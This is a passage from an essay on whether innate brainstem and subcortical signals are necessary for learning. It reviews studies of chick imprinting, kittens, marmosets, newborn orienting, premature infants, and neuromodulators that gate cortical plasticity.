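These neurons were in the caudolateral nidopallium, a part of the pallium that combines information from different senses and takes part in decisions. Their location is a problem for the view that innate signals come from subcortical regions. If their selectivity arises in the nidopallium, a region that does advanced learned processing also has useful content before the chick has seen a face, which Byrnes's definition of learning from scratch excludes.

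But the neurons may inherit their selectivity from an earlier stage of processing. This region gets much of its visual input through the tectum, and about a third of the face neurons had their longest selective response only after the picture disappeared, which suggests later processing rather than initial detection. *Face detection mechanisms* suggests that an earlier detector passes the signal to them, and names the amygdala as a candidate. The obvious next step would be to record from the tectum and amygdala of chicks that have never seen a face.

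The study's recordings show that some neurons distinguish a face pattern from similar ones. The researchers did not test whether a chick needs these neurons to learn anything. When the University of Trento announced the study, it went well beyond this evidence by claiming that learning would be impossible without innate mechanisms of this kind.

### How thyroid hormone opens the sensitive period

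Chicks normally imprint only in the first few days after hatching. The start of this sensitive period depends on thyroid hormone, which the thyroid gland releases in a mostly inactive form called T4. The enzyme Dio2 converts T4 to the active form, T3, in the small blood vessels of the brain. T3 in the brain peaks around hatching and rises further when a chick imprints.

McCabe reports that blocking the enzyme prevents imprinting, even if researchers inject the blocker only into the IMM. Giving chicks extra T3 makes training more effective and extends the sensitive period by several days. Extra T3 cannot extend the period beyond about ten days after hatching, so something else must also help to close it.

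T3 is a clear example of a gating signal. It contains no information about hens or boxes, and it allows a chick to imprint on whichever is in front of it. Matsushima and colleagues report that T3 also strengthens the chick's preference for biological motion, the way animals move. This could explain how a chick that has first imprinted on something artificial can still become attached to a hen. The first imprinting raises T3, which keeps the sensitive period open while this preference draws the chick towards other birds.

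This seems to contradict the older finding that imprinting ends the sensitive period. Imprinted chicks avoid unfamiliar objects and so appear no longer able to learn about them, but McCabe points out that chicks avoiding a second object can eventually imprint on it if they spend long enough with it. Chicks may therefore lose their willingness to approach new things before they lose their capacity to learn about them.

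### Boxes, balls and nearly empty worlds

Chicks imprint on boxes, cylinders and balls, which is the most obvious objection to giving the bias an important role. Fifteen minutes with a red box is enough, although it has no eyes or beak. The attraction to hens is therefore not necessary for learning an object. But it affects how well chicks learn, since *Stability and individual variability of social attachment in imprinting* reports stronger preferences in chicks trained on something they already found attractive.

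However, the box experiments do not remove every bias. The boxes glow and rotate, and McCabe lists rotation among the movements that attract chicks with no visual experience. Chicks also have unlearned colour preferences. The experiments show that imprinting does not require hen-like features, but not that it would work equally well on a dull, motionless object.

Justin Wood's group has taken the objection further by raising chicks in chambers whose walls are computer displays. In *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence* (Wood, Ullman and colleagues, 2024), eight chicks spent their first four days with a single virtual object that moved around and never passed behind anything. Each chick then watched its object go behind one of two screens. In the first minute, all eight spent more time near the screen hiding it. When a screen instead covered the object and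 carried it to one side, seven of the eight still went to the right place.

In a second experiment, the object disappeared behind one screen and always came out from behind the other. Four chicks saw this happen thousands of times, and four others saw objects behave normally. In the test, both groups searched behind the screen where the object had vanished. The first group had apparently not learned that the object would be behind the other screen, even though they had never seen it reappear anywhere else. There were few chicks, but each completed hundreds of trials, and all behaved the same way.

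Wood and colleagues also summarise earlier experiments in which chicks raised with one object recognised it from new angles, against new backgrounds and at new speeds. The chicks did not need a hen, or anything that looked like one, to do this. Much of a chick's ability to see objects therefore seems to develop without a social target.

The chicks expected hidden objects to continue to exist, even though they had no experience of hidden objects. These results therefore add to the list of things that are innate, and do not show that chicks learn to see without innate help. Wood and colleagues suggest that the expectation may come from spontaneous activity in the retina before hatching. Chicks still need to see objects moving slowly and smoothly to develop normal object recognition.

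The chambers also partly replace the bias that would normally guide a chick towards a good target, because a chick with only one object in view cannot choose the wrong one. The experimenters act as the perfect curator from the earlier thought experiment. They also left the imprinting mechanism intact. The test relies on a chick wanting to return to the object it has imprinted on, so the chicks had an innate motive even though the object was not social.

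### How far chicks resemble mammals

A chick has no cortex in the strict sense, because much of its pallium consists of clusters of neurons rather than the stacked layers of the mammalian cortex. Matsushima and colleagues regard the IMM as a counterpart of the cortex, including its association areas, but Kobylkov and colleagues say that birds have no direct counterparts of the cortical face areas in mammals. Chicks show that a brain can successfully combine a crude bias with a separate learning system, but given these differences, they can't show that the cortex uses the same learning rules as the IMM or needs the same kind of bias to learn.

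The division between higher and lower structures is also less clear in birds than the two-process theory might suggest. *Imprinting modulates processing of visual information in the visual wulst of chicks* reports that chicks lost an established preference after researchers destroyed the entopallium, the part of the forebrain where the visual route through the tectum ends. Destroying the visual wulst, which receives the other main visual route, did not have this effect. The chicks without an entopallium may not have been able to see the pictures well enough. If they could, the learned preference depends on visual signals that come through the tectum, as the unlearned one may.

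Chicks also have to learn much sooner than babies. A chick that follows the wrong thing on its first day may die, while a baby cannot follow anything, and its relatives come to it, so it sees faces anyway. A strong early bias could therefore matter more to a chick than to a baby.

### Learning what to value

Unlike learning to recognise faces, imprinting makes the chick want the object. In one experiment that McCabe describes, chicks spent up to an hour with a red or a yellow stimulus and could then press a pedal to see either colour. After 15 minutes of exposure, they pressed to see the new colour, consistent with their brief preference for novelty, but after an hour they pressed to see the familiar one. Exposure had led them to work for the sight of a particular colour, although nothing in their development had given that colour a special value.

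The innate part of imprinting is mainly a procedure for acquiring a value. The chick becomes attached to whatever it gets to know during the sensitive period, and its biases influence what that will be. A chick that meets a red box instead of a hen still learns, but it comes to value the box. This is close to the thought experiment in which the brainstem pulls attention to ceiling lights. Of the four claims about need, imprinting therefore best supports the claim that innate signals determine what an animal learns about and comes to value. The drift towards a stuffed hen suggests that the bias can also correct the attachment later, so it is not only scaffolding for the first few hours.

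The evidence that a chick needs the bias to become generally capable is much weaker. Chicks without an IMM cannot imprint, but they can still learn to tell two visual stimuli apart in other tasks. Chicks raised with virtual objects understand a good deal about how objects behave. These are simple abilities, though, and the experiments cover only the first days or weeks of life.

*Perihatch surge of thyroid hormone drives cognitive flexibility in newborn chicks*, however, reports that imprinted chicks did better than chicks that had not imprinted when a task changed or its rule reversed. It attributes this to the surge of the thyroid hormone T3 around hatching, acting through a region that some researchers compare to the mammalian prefrontal cortex. If so, early signals can affect how flexibly a chick learns things unrelated to its mother. But this signal is a hormone from a gland in the neck.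 It affects how readily the brain learns and carries no information about what a hen looks like. A chick could therefore depend on the surge for its general ability without needing any innate attraction to hens.

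## Orienting reflexes and what happens when the brainstem is impaired early

When a door slams, a newborn may stop kicking and move its eyes and head towards the noise. This is the orienting reflex, an unlearned turn of the eyes, ears and head towards a new or sudden event, together with a brief rise in alertness. Ivan Pavlov called it the "What is it?" reflex. His dogs would fail to perform a trained response when a visitor entered the laboratory, because they were inspecting the visitor. The reflex weakens if the same event repeats, and returns when something changes.

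### From a sudden movement to a turn of the head

Suppose that a cat walks in at the left edge of a baby's view.

1. The movement excites cells in the retina, and a signal reaches the upper layers of the right superior colliculus. There the cat produces a peak of activity at one place on the map of the visual field. In healthy adult macaques this signal seems to travel through the primary visual cortex, but in a newborn it may come straight from the eye.
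2. The activity spreads to the deeper layers. If the cat mews, other brainstem circuits work out the direction by comparing what reaches the two ears, and the sound adds to the peak that the movement has already produced.
3. Peaks at different places suppress each other, so the baby does not try to look at two things at once. The basal ganglia, a group of structures that help to select actions, also restrain the deeper layers. The eyes move only when this restraint lifts.
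4. Cells at the winning place fire a burst. Their position on the map determines the direction and size of the movement.
5. Other circuits in the brainstem turn that position into commands for the muscles of the eyes and neck. The eyes are lighter than the head and arrive first. As the head catches up, another reflex turns the eyes back in their sockets, which keeps the cat in view.

A young baby often needs several small eye movements to bring the cat to the centre of gaze, while an adult would make one. People see fine detail only there, in a patch about as wide as a thumb at arm's length. The cortex then receives a picture it can learn from instead of a blur.

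### Choosing what to learn from

The orienting reflex makes what a baby sees next depend on what it has just noticed. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a room has 20 places to look and that 100 brief events happen there in a day. A baby that looked around at random would see about five of them, while one whose reflex caught 80% of events would see 80. Because the reflex weakens with repetition, the baby soon stops turning toward a flapping curtain and can look at something it has not yet got used to. The reflex therefore raises the share of useful views, although it contains no information about cats or curtains.

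Orienting reflexes help select what the cortex learns from, but this selection can go wrong. A baby that cannot ignore bright or noisy objects will spend less time looking at and listening to people. *Hyper-Reactivity to Salience Limits Social Interaction Among Infants Born Pre-term* links this problem to weaker social engagement in premature infants and in infant siblings of autistic children.

Even if a learner needs to aim its gaze, it may not need eye movements to do so. In 1997, Gilchrist, Brown and Findlay described a young woman who had never been able to move her eyes. She made quick head movements instead, in much the same pattern as other people's eye movements, and could read at near-normal speed.

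Orienting also survives in animals and children who lack most of their cortex. Bjorn Merker's 2007 review, *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex*, describes rats that lost their cortex soon after birth but still played and found their way around. It also describes children with hydranencephaly, a condition in which fluid replaces most of the cortex before birth. Many of these children turn towards sounds, and some turn towards things they see.

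The children's orienting seems to conflict with the macaque recordings, in which the colliculi stopped responding to pictures when researchers silenced the route through the cortex. The age at which the damage occurs may explain the difference. *The Evolution of the Pulvinar Complex in Primates* reports that primates keep more vision if they lose their primary visual cortex before birth or in early infancy, probably because new connections form or early ones persist. The children therefore show that a brain can orient without a cortex, but a typical baby's brain may not do so. They also remain severely disabled and do not learn to talk, so orienting is of limited use without a cortex to learn from it.

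### Held and Hein's kittens

In 1963, Richard Held and Alan Hein tested whether an animal could learn to use its eyes just by seeing or also had to move itself. They raised ten pairs of kittens. In eight of the pairs, both kittens lived in darkness until one was strong enough to pull the other, at about 8 to 12 weeks old. The pair then spent three hours a day in a drum with striped walls. One kitten walked around in a harness. The other sat in a small gondola, which bars and chains carried through the same turns and distances. Both saw the stripes move in much the same way, but only the first kitten caused the movement by walking.

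The active kittens learned to stretch out their paws when someone lowered them towards a table, and to blink when an object came towards them. They also avoided the deep side of a "visual cliff", a sheet of glass with a shallow drop under one half and a deep drop under the other. Their passive partners did none of this reliably, and stepped onto the deep side about as readily as the shallow one. But after two days of moving freely in a lit room, the passive kittens behaved normally.

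The passive kittens had something close to the perfect curator from the earlier thought experiment, since another kitten chose their views as it explored. They still did not learn to guide their own movements. Held and Hein concluded that a kitten must connect its own movements with the changes they cause in what it sees.

Other researchers suspected that the passive kittens had stopped paying attention because nothing they did made any difference. Richard Walk and his colleagues reported that kittens that could not walk around still came to avoid the deep side if they had something lively to watch, such as moving toy cars. This is evidence against the idea that judging depth requires self-produced movement. In 1970, Hein, Held and Gower replied with an experiment in which each kitten walked with one eye open and rode passively with the other. Each kitten could later guide its movements using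 the "walking" eye but not the "riding" eye. This rules out the explanation that the passive kittens were generally unwell or frightened, but the kittens may still have paid less attention while riding.

Because the passive kittens recovered quickly, they may instead have seen perfectly well but not yet learned what to do about what they saw. If so, the experiment is about linking vision to action, and recognising objects may need much less movement. Which interpretation is right also matters for understanding what happens when the eye muscles stop sending signals to the brain, since these signals can affect whether the visual cortex changes at all.

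Both kittens had a normal brainstem, so the experiment does not test whether an innate signal is necessary. It does give a reason why one might be useful. A learner that must act to learn has to start acting before it knows which actions are worthwhile, and reflexes are one way to start.

### Early damage to the pulvinar in marmosets

Mundinano and colleagues (2018) removed an innate source of input by making small lesions in one part of the pulvinar in infant marmosets, which are small monkeys. As adults, the animals still reached and grasped badly, and several cortical areas that guide such movements had developed abnormally.

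The lesion destroyed the relay in a pathway that exists mainly in early life. *Plasticity of Visual Pathways and Function in the Developing Brain* explains that fibres run from the retina to this part of the pulvinar without passing through the superior colliculus. The pulvinar cells there connect directly to MT, a cortical area that responds to movement. These retinal fibres are most numerous in a marmoset's first month, which corresponds to a period before birth in humans and other primates. Only a few remain in adulthood.

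This looks like scaffolding in the strict sense, because a temporary pathway seems to have a permanent effect on the cortex. James Bourne, whose group carried out the marmoset studies, describes its work as showing an "essential role" for this region in early life, in a summary for *The 15th Asia-Pacific Conference on Vision* (2019). We would expect the same damage to matter less in adults. *Optic ataxia in patients with thalamic lesions* reports that people with pulvinar damage typically do not have optic ataxia, a difficulty in reaching accurately for things they can see. The result surprised the researchers, partly because temporarily silencing a different part of the pulvinar in macaques had made reaching slow and inaccurate. Since these studies differ in species and in the part of the pulvinar affected, making the same lesion in adult marmosets would better test whether age matters.

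The marmoset results support one of the four claims about need, the one about a single skill. The missing pathway would have supplied the cortex with visual data and activity, and nothing suggests that it marked anything as important. To develop normally, MT might have needed the particular pattern of those signals or just enough activity. The lesion cannot show which, for the same reasons that most lesions are poor tests of whether a signal is instructive or permissive.

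### Listening to speech, and to monkeys

Newborns can't reach for objects, but they can listen, which takes less aiming than looking. Vouloumanos and Werker (2007) gave babies aged one to four days a pacifier that triggered a sound when they sucked hard enough. The babies sucked more for speech than for artificial sounds with similar changes in pitch and timing.

A 2010 experiment by Vouloumanos, Hauser and colleagues suggests that any innate preference for speech is part of a broader one. They let 30 newborns hear nonsense speech and rhesus monkey calls. The newborns showed no detectable preference between the two but preferred both to synthetic sounds. Sixteen three-month-olds preferred speech. The broad preference apparently narrows as babies hear people talk, much as a vague attraction to face-like patterns gives way to knowledge of real faces.

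Newborn hearing is harder to interpret than newborn sight because babies hear for weeks before birth. The womb muffles high frequencies but lets through the rhythm and melody of speech, especially the mother's. DeCasper and Fifer showed in 1980 that newborns will suck in a particular rhythm to hear their own mother's voice instead of another woman's, a preference they must have learned. A preference for speech could have the same origin. The monkey calls partly address this possibility, since no fetus had heard them, but they may share enough acoustic features with voices for a preference learned in the womb to extend to them. Researchers can't keep a human fetus from hearing its mother, the way they can keep a chick from seeing by incubating it in the dark.

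The experiments also don't show which part of the brain produces the preference. It could be the brainstem, where signals from the ear pass through several nuclei before reaching the cortex, or the auditory cortex, which is already active in newborns.

### Reynolds's account of language

Many linguists have argued that children need innate knowledge of grammar because what they hear seems too limited to learn a language from. In *An attentional-bias account of language emergence* (2026), Brett Reynolds proposes that evolution supplied a simpler innate tendency to treat communication addressed to us as unusually reliable evidence. The typical example is a parent looking at a baby and speaking in a slow, sing-song voice. Reynolds sums up the idea as "Selection targeted what we notice, not what we compute," and attributes the rest of language acquisition to general learning.

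He states this in the terms of active inference, a theory in which the brain constantly predicts its input and then reduces its errors by learning or acting. Each piece of evidence has a "precision", meaning how reliable the brain takes it to be. In the simplest version of such a model, a learner expects a value μ, observes x, and changes its expectation by

Δμ = (x − μ) × πₑ / (πₑ + πₚ)

where πₑ is the precision of the evidence and πₚ is the precision of the existing expectation. Suppose πₚ is 4. If overheard speech has a precision of 1, the learner closes 20% of the gap between expectation and observation each time. If speech addressed to the learner has a precision of 4, it closes 50%. With these weights fixed, and the same sound each time, it would take 11 overheard examples to close 90% of the gap but only 4 addressed ones. (The figures are invented.)

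A learner can also reduce the error by changing the sounds it makes until they match what it expects to hear. Reynolds therefore thinks the same bias explains why babies copy speech, without a separate system for imitation. The bias selects data and also determines how much the learner changes in response to it, so it is partly a gating signal.

Reynolds compares language with human echolocation. Some blind people learn to navigate by clicking their tongues and listening to the echoes. Evolution presumably did not design a human brain circuit for this complex skill, so complexity alone does not show that an ability has its own innate machinery. But the example doesn't show that language resembles echolocation. Almost every child learns a language, while few people learn to echolocate, and the attentional bias has to account for that difference.

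The evidence for such a bias is incomplete. *What animals can tell us about attentional prerequisites of language acquisition* argues that researchers have been too quick to conclude that humans have unique attentional adaptations for language. Nencheva and Lew-Williams, in *Understanding why infant-directed speech supports learning*, point out that most studies have measured infants' overall preference for this kind of speech without explaining how it directs attention from moment to moment. Some cues also seem unnecessary, since blind children learn to talk without eye contact and deaf children learn sign languages without hearing a voice. The bias would therefore have to respond to being addressed in whatever way is available.

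Reynolds proposes three tests: measuring newborns' preferences, recording their brain responses with a light-based scanner, and replaying recorded experience to a computer model while varying the weight given to different kinds of events. The third is the most relevant to whether the innate bias toward addressed speech is necessary, because experimenters could set the weight on that speech to zero and see whether the model still learned. If Reynolds is right, a small innate bias could matter a great deal, since people learn much of what they know through language.

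### Babies whose brainstem signals are slow

Ronny Geva, a psychologist at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, has followed premature babies whose brainstems pass on signals slowly, since researchers can't experimentally remove a baby's orienting reflex and severe brainstem malformations are usually fatal.

Her group measures this with the auditory brainstem response. An audiologist plays runs of about a thousand clicks into the baby's ear while electrodes on the scalp record electrical activity. Averaging the recordings reveals small waves in the first few milliseconds after a click. Wave I comes from the auditory nerve, and wave V from near the inferior colliculus, the midbrain's hearing centre. The time between these two waves shows how quickly the signal travels up the brainstem.

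Geva's group classifies a baby's brainstem function as compromised if certain waves are more than 1.5 standard deviations late for the baby's age, or if the intervals between them are too long by the same margin. About one healthy baby in 15 would exceed that cutoff on any single measure, so some of these babies are probably just at the slow end of normal. The studies excluded babies with serious brain injury, and the slowness usually disappears quickly, so "brainstem impairment" is a strong term for what is a mild and temporary delay.

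The group recruited its cohorts from one Israeli hospital, and the studies overlap, so results at different ages are not independent replications. The families were all middle-class.

In *Neonatal brainstem dysfunction risks infant social engagement* (2011), Geva, Sopher and colleagues recruited 125 babies born early and tested 108 of them at four months, 40 with compromised brainstem function and 68 without. An experimenter played with each baby under several conditions. Babies in the compromised group looked away sooner when the experimenter leaned in and talked to them face to face, but the two groups behaved alike when she wore a mask or held a toy in front of her face. The compromised group did engage with faces, and may have looked away sooner because they found direct contact overwhelming.

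Geva, Schreiber and colleagues, in *Neonatal brainstem dysfunction after preterm birth predicts behavioral inhibition* (2014), tested 66 infants at 12 months by having a parent leave the room briefly. They classified about two thirds of the infants with neonatal brainstem dysfunction as behaviourally inhibited, meaning withdrawn or distressed under stress, compared with 40% of the others. The reported statistics correspond to 17 of 26 infants and 16 of 40. If just one of those 17 had been classified as not inhibited, the difference would not have been statistically significant. The result is weak evidence on its own, though a larger sample might well confirm it.

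In *Brainstem as a developmental gateway to social attention* (2017), Geva, Dital and colleagues tested 44 children at about age eight, 25 with normal newborn results and 19 in a compromised group. In one task, a cue sometimes warned that a target was about to appear. The normal group adjusted how quickly they looked at the target according to the cue, but the compromised group did not. In another task, the children watched two people having a conversation, or films of birds. When the conversation was unemotional, the normal group was more drawn to the person speaking than to the moving birds, while the compromised group was more drawn to the birds. The groups did not differ in this way when the conversation was happy, sad or angry.

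The differences at age eight were fairly large, accounting for about 15 to 20% of the relevant variation in the children's gaze. But small studies that report significant results tend to overestimate effects, and this one examined several measures of gaze and brain activity. It did not measure intelligence or school performance.

### Following the babies to 17

The longest study is *The role of focused attention in learning from early childhood to late adolescence*, by Burstein, Sabag and colleagues (2024). It started with 175 babies born between 30 and 35 weeks of pregnancy. Of the 169 with usable recordings, 51 had compromised brainstem function.

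At 16 months, the children played with toys while researchers coded how much of the time each one showed "focused attention". This meant looking steadily at a toy, usually while handling it deliberately, with an intent expression and little other movement. The 45 children tested from the compromised group spent less time doing this than the 87 others, a moderate difference of a little over half a standard deviation. Slower conduction up the brainstem was associated with less focused attention, but the correlation (r = −0.26) accounts for only about 7% of the variation between children.

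Children with more focused attention also did better on tests of mental development (r = 0.30), understanding language (0.20) and speaking (0.17). In a statistical model relating these measures, brainstem speed was indirectly linked to language through focused attention, but not significantly through how much the child simply looked at the toys. An orienting reflex that turns a child towards something may therefore do little for learning unless the child then keeps examining it.

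Only 47 of the original 175 participants took part at age 17. Those who had spent more time in focused attention as toddlers rated themselves as more effective at school (r = 0.46, n = 43), though with so few participants the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.7. Only 25 teenagers did a new test of focused attention, in which they built models out of cutlery during a video call. The eight from the compromised group did not differ significantly from the other 17, but the study is too small to show whether the early difference lasts.

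### Whether the brainstem is responsible

Several other factors could explain these results, including sex. In Burstein and colleagues' sample, 29% of the compromised group were girls, compared with 53% of the normal group, and girls were ahead in language at 16 months. The researchers left sex out of their final model because the model that included it fitted the data poorly. This imbalance weakens the evidence for a link between the brainstem and language. It matters less for the difference in focused attention, which did not vary significantly by sex.

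The compromised group was also born a few days earlier on average. *Effects of Gestational Age and Early Parenting on Children's Social Inhibition* reports that children born earlier are more likely to be socially inhibited at age six. Burstein and colleagues found no significant correlation between gestational age and the outcomes they measured, and their sample covered a narrow range of gestational ages, so earlier birth probably explains only part of the difference.

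A slow response to clicks may also be a sign of slow development throughout the brain. Brainstem nerve fibres gain their insulating coating at around this age, and a baby whose fibres gain it late may also develop late elsewhere. The click test also doesn't measure the superior colliculus or the orienting reflex. A baby with a slow auditory pathway might have trouble with language because it hears speech slightly less well, even though it passed its hearing test. Burstein and colleagues list several of these possibilities.

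The baby's surroundings matter too. Aija, Leppänen and colleagues (2024), in *Exposure to the parents' speech*, found that premature infants who heard more of their parents' speech in hospital later had a stronger preference for faces. Parents may also talk less to a baby that keeps looking away, which could make a small early difference larger.

Outside Israel, *Newborn Neurobehavior Is Related to Later Neurodevelopment and Social Cognition Skills* followed children born extremely early. Those who were better at turning towards sounds around their due date had better language and social skills at two. This test measures orienting more directly than the clicks do, but a very premature baby's general health could affect both its orienting and its later progress.

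### Infants later diagnosed with autism

Autism often involves reduced attention to other people, so a failure of early social orienting could be a cause. In 2013, Jones and Klin tested this by repeatedly tracking infants' eyes from two months of age and later recording which infants were diagnosed with autism. At two months, those infants looked at people's eyes about as much as the others did, but their looking then declined. The main comparison included only 11 boys with autism. However, *Visual scanning of social stimuli in preterm and autism spectrum disorder children*, a more recent paper, also describes the decline between two and six months as characteristic.

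This timing suggests that the newborn's pull towards faces works normally, but that whatever should take over from it does not. The change begins at about the age when, according to the two-process theory, learned cortical systems start to control where babies look. If this is right, early orienting is not enough for a lasting interest in people. For example, the infants may have found looking at faces less rewarding, even though they looked at them normally at first.

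Two other findings suggest an earlier difference. Di Giorgio and colleagues (2016) reported that newborns with an autistic older sibling had different preferences for face-like patterns and biological motion. But most such siblings are never diagnosed with autism, and it was not yet known which of these newborns would be. In a much larger study than Geva's, Miron and colleagues (2021) compared the hearing-screening records of 321 newborns later diagnosed with autism with those of about 139,000 others, and found that the autistic group had slower brainstem responses on average. *Evidence for Brainstem Contributions to Autism Spectrum Disorders* sets out the broader case that atypical brainstem development affects later behaviour. None of this shows that the slow responses cause autism, since the genes involved may affect the brainstem and the cortex separately.

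### General ability or attention

Geva's groups differ most in how long children tolerate direct eye contact, how they cope with stress, how alert they are to warnings and what they prefer to watch. At four months, the babies already differed in face-to-face contact, but the groups' average scores on a test of mental development were almost the same, at 88 and 89. However, tests at that age are crude, and focused attention was linked to mental development later on, so attention and ability are hard to separate.

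ACAMH's *Preterm infants have social cognition deficits which improve in childhood* summarises a study by Dean and colleagues that partly separates social attention from cognitive ability. Premature infants looked less at social images than full-term infants at seven to nine months, but had caught up by the age of five. They still scored lower on cognitive tests at five, mainly because of language. Their scores were not associated with how much they had looked at social images at either age, so a lack of interest in people apparently did not cause the lower scores.

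Many autistic people similarly have average or high general ability despite lasting differences in social attention. The human evidence therefore best fits the claim that innate orienting affects what children attend to and care about. Orienting may also speed up some learning, particularly of language, by helping children stay alert and concentrate. None of the premature children had a loss of general ability that we can trace to the brainstem, but their brainstems worked almost normally, and they had many other ways of learning about the world.

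## Signals that permit cortical change, and activity before experience

Turning a baby's eyes towards a cat gives the baby's cortex an image of the cat, but the cortex may learn little from it. A drowsy baby can see much the same thing as an alert one and retain less of it. Clusters of neurons below the cortex release chemicals when an animal wakes, is frightened or gets a reward, and these chemicals seem to explain part of the difference. They may act as gating signals, which permit the cortex to change, as thyroid hormone permits a chick to imprint.

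Other signals act before there is anything to see. Early in development, neurons in the eye and the thalamus fire in organised patterns without any outside cause, and the brain can learn from these patterns much as it later learns from experience.

### The three-factor rule

The psychologist Donald Hebb proposed in 1949 that a connection between two neurons grows stronger when the first repeatedly helps to make the second fire. On its own, this rule would have the cortex learn from almost everything, because an animal's neurons fire together all day, mostly in response to things that are not worth remembering. Gerstner, Lehmann and colleagues (2018), in *Eligibility Traces and Plasticity on Behavioral Time Scales*, review a family of rules that add a third factor, such as a chemical that signals reward or surprise. In its simplest form, the rule is

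Δw = η × g × x × y

where Δw is the change in the strength of a connection, η is the learning rate, g is the gate, x is the activity of the input neuron and y is the activity of the output neuron.

In an invented example, a connection starts at a strength of 1 and the learning rate is 0.002. For ten seconds, the input neuron fires at a constant 10 times a second and the output neuron at a constant 5. With the gate fully open (g = 1), the connection gains 0.1 a second and ends at 2. With g = 0.1 it ends at 1.1, and with g = 0 it stays at 1. The same experience, with the same activity in these neurons, could therefore strengthen the connection a lot in one animal, a little in another and not at all in a third.

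Rewards often arrive a few seconds after the behaviour that earned them, when the neurons involved have stopped firing. Gerstner and colleagues explain that joint activity can leave a temporary marker at the connection, called an eligibility trace. The connection's strength changes only if the third factor arrives before the trace fades. If the trace decays with a time constant of two seconds, a third factor that arrives two seconds late still produces 37% of the full change. Gerstner and colleagues also describe experiments that support traces lasting for seconds in the striatum, the hippocampus and the cortex.

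A gate of this kind can't carry much information at any one moment. The neurons that release these chemicals mostly send branches to large parts of the cortex, so many connections receive roughly the same value of g. Backpropagation, the standard method for training artificial networks, gives each neuron its own error signal, so a layer of 1,000 neurons receives 1,000 numbers instead of the single number a broadcast gate supplies at a time.

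A single number can still be informative if it changes at the right moments. Suppose an animal hears a high tone and a low tone 100 times each, and each presentation strengthens that tone's connections by 0.01 when the gate is fully open (g = 1). If g is always 0.5, the connections for each tone gain 0.5. If g is 1 during every high tone and 0 during every low tone, its average is the same, but the connections for the high tone gain 1 and those for the low tone gain nothing. The constant gate only permits change, while the timed gate also acts as a teaching signal and requires another circuit that can tell the tones apart.

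### Kittens with one eye closed

Much of the early work on gating used kittens. *Sensitive and critical periods in visual sensory deprivation* recounts how David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel closed one eye in newborn kittens for at least a month. Afterwards, over 98% of the neurons they recorded in the primary visual cortex no longer responded to that eye. When they closed both eyes, more than half of the neurons continued to respond to both. A closed eye therefore seems to lose its influence because it competes with an open one. Closing one eye is a convenient test of plasticity, because neurons should keep responding to both eyes if something prevents the cortex from changing.

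In 1982, the neurophysiologist Wolf Singer reported such a test on five four-week-old kittens that had grown up in darkness. He damaged the intralaminar nuclei, clusters of neurons deep in the thalamus, on the left side only. He also cut most of the bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of the cortex, and closed the right eye. Both halves then received signals from the same open eye. In the undamaged half, most neurons came to respond only to that eye, as they usually do when the other eye is closed, but in the damaged half most still responded to both eyes.

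This looks like a gate stuck near zero, but weaker firing could also explain it. The kittens at first ignored things they saw on the side opposite the damage, and the neurons in the damaged half responded weakly and were less selective for the orientation of edges. If those neurons had been firing less all along, x and y would have been lower, and the connections would have changed less even with a normal gate.

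The companion paper, *Central core control of developmental plasticity in the kitten visual cortex* (1982), describes the opposite experiment. Singer and Josef Rauschecker showed patterns to anaesthetised kittens, whose visual cortex normally changes little, whatever they see. The cortex did change when electrical stimulation of pathways from the midbrain and thalamus accompanied the patterns.

Singer later helped to correct his own account of the lesions. Bear, Kleinschmidt and Singer (1988), in *Experience-dependent modifications of kitten striate cortex are not prevented by thalamic lesions*, tested whether damage to the intralaminar nuclei explained the lesions' effect. The visual cortex of kittens with lesions that included these nuclei still changed with experience, so this damage was apparently not the cause. The original surgery may have damaged something else, such as fibres that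 pass through that part of the thalamus to the cortex.

Signals from the eye muscles also seemed to permit cortical change. In 1983, Pierre Buisseret and Singer cut the nerve branches that carry sensation from these muscles in kittens raised in the dark. They then closed one eye or made the kittens squint. Either treatment normally leaves most cortical neurons responding to only one eye, but in these kittens most neurons continued to respond to both. Buisseret, Gary-Bobo and Trotter (*Recovery of orientation selectivity in kitten primary visual cortex*, 1981) had found that cutting these nerves slowed the cortex's recovery after kittens were raised in the dark, which suggests that the signals make change easier but aren't strictly necessary for it.

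How this signal works is less clear. The review *Proprioceptors in extraocular muscles* reports that the eye muscles of most mammals lack the usual stretch sensors. Some information about stretch still reaches the brain. In *Excitation of units in the lateral geniculate and contiguous nuclei of the cat*, Donaldson and Dixon (1980) stretched the eye muscles of anaesthetised cats in the dark, and 21 of 76 neurons in the lateral geniculate nucleus responded. According to *Gating of retinal transmission by afferent eye position and movement signals* (1989), passive eye movement mainly helps retinal signals pass through this nucleus just after the eye has moved. The muscle signals may therefore work by raising x, the input that reaches the cortex, rather than by changing g.

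These signals might carry information as well as permit cortical change. Milleret, Buisseret and Gary-Bobo (1988), in *Development of the kitten visual cortex*, report that the direction of a kitten's eye movements matters, which would be odd if the signals only switched change on or off. However, side-to-side eye movements also sweep vertical edges across the retina, and the cortex could learn from that alone.

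Chemicals that spread widely through the cortex are better candidates for a signal that permits cortical change. Noradrenaline comes from a small cluster of brainstem neurons, the locus coeruleus. In 1976, Takuji Kasamatsu and John Pettigrew depleted it in kittens with a toxin, and the kittens' visual cortex no longer adapted when one eye was closed. Paradiso, Bear and Daniels used the same toxin in *Effects of Intracortical Infusion of 6-Hydroxydopamine* and found that whenever plasticity was lost, cortical noradrenaline had fallen by at least 50%. But when other researchers depleted noradrenaline in different ways, plasticity survived.

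Mark Bear and Singer offered an explanation in 1986. They partly destroyed the supply of noradrenaline in some kittens and the supply of acetylcholine, which comes from the basal forebrain, in others. Neither operation alone stopped the cortex from adapting, but doing both greatly impaired its ability to adapt. Apparently either chemical can allow the cortex to change when the other is scarce.

### Reshaping an adult rat's map of sound

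The kitten experiments mostly removed a signal, whereas Kilgard and Merzenich (1998), in *Cortical map reorganization enabled by nucleus basalis activity*, switched one on at chosen moments. The signal came from the nucleus basalis, the part of the basal forebrain that supplies the cortex with acetylcholine. They studied the auditory cortex of adult rats, which contains a map of pitch ordered from low tones to high tones.

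In *Nucleus basalis activity enables spatial and temporal plasticity in rat auditory cortex*, Kilgard (1998) implanted a stimulating electrode in the nucleus basalis of 21 rats. Each rat was then placed in a soundproof chamber, where it could move freely and heard a tone every 8 to 40 seconds. A fifth of a second of weak electrical stimulation accompanied each tone. Each rat received 300 to 500 of these pairings a day for 20 to 25 days. The rats didn't visibly react, and sleeping rats didn't wake. A day after the last session, Kilgard anaesthetised each rat and recorded from 70 to 110 places in its auditory cortex, without knowing which tone had been paired with the stimulation.

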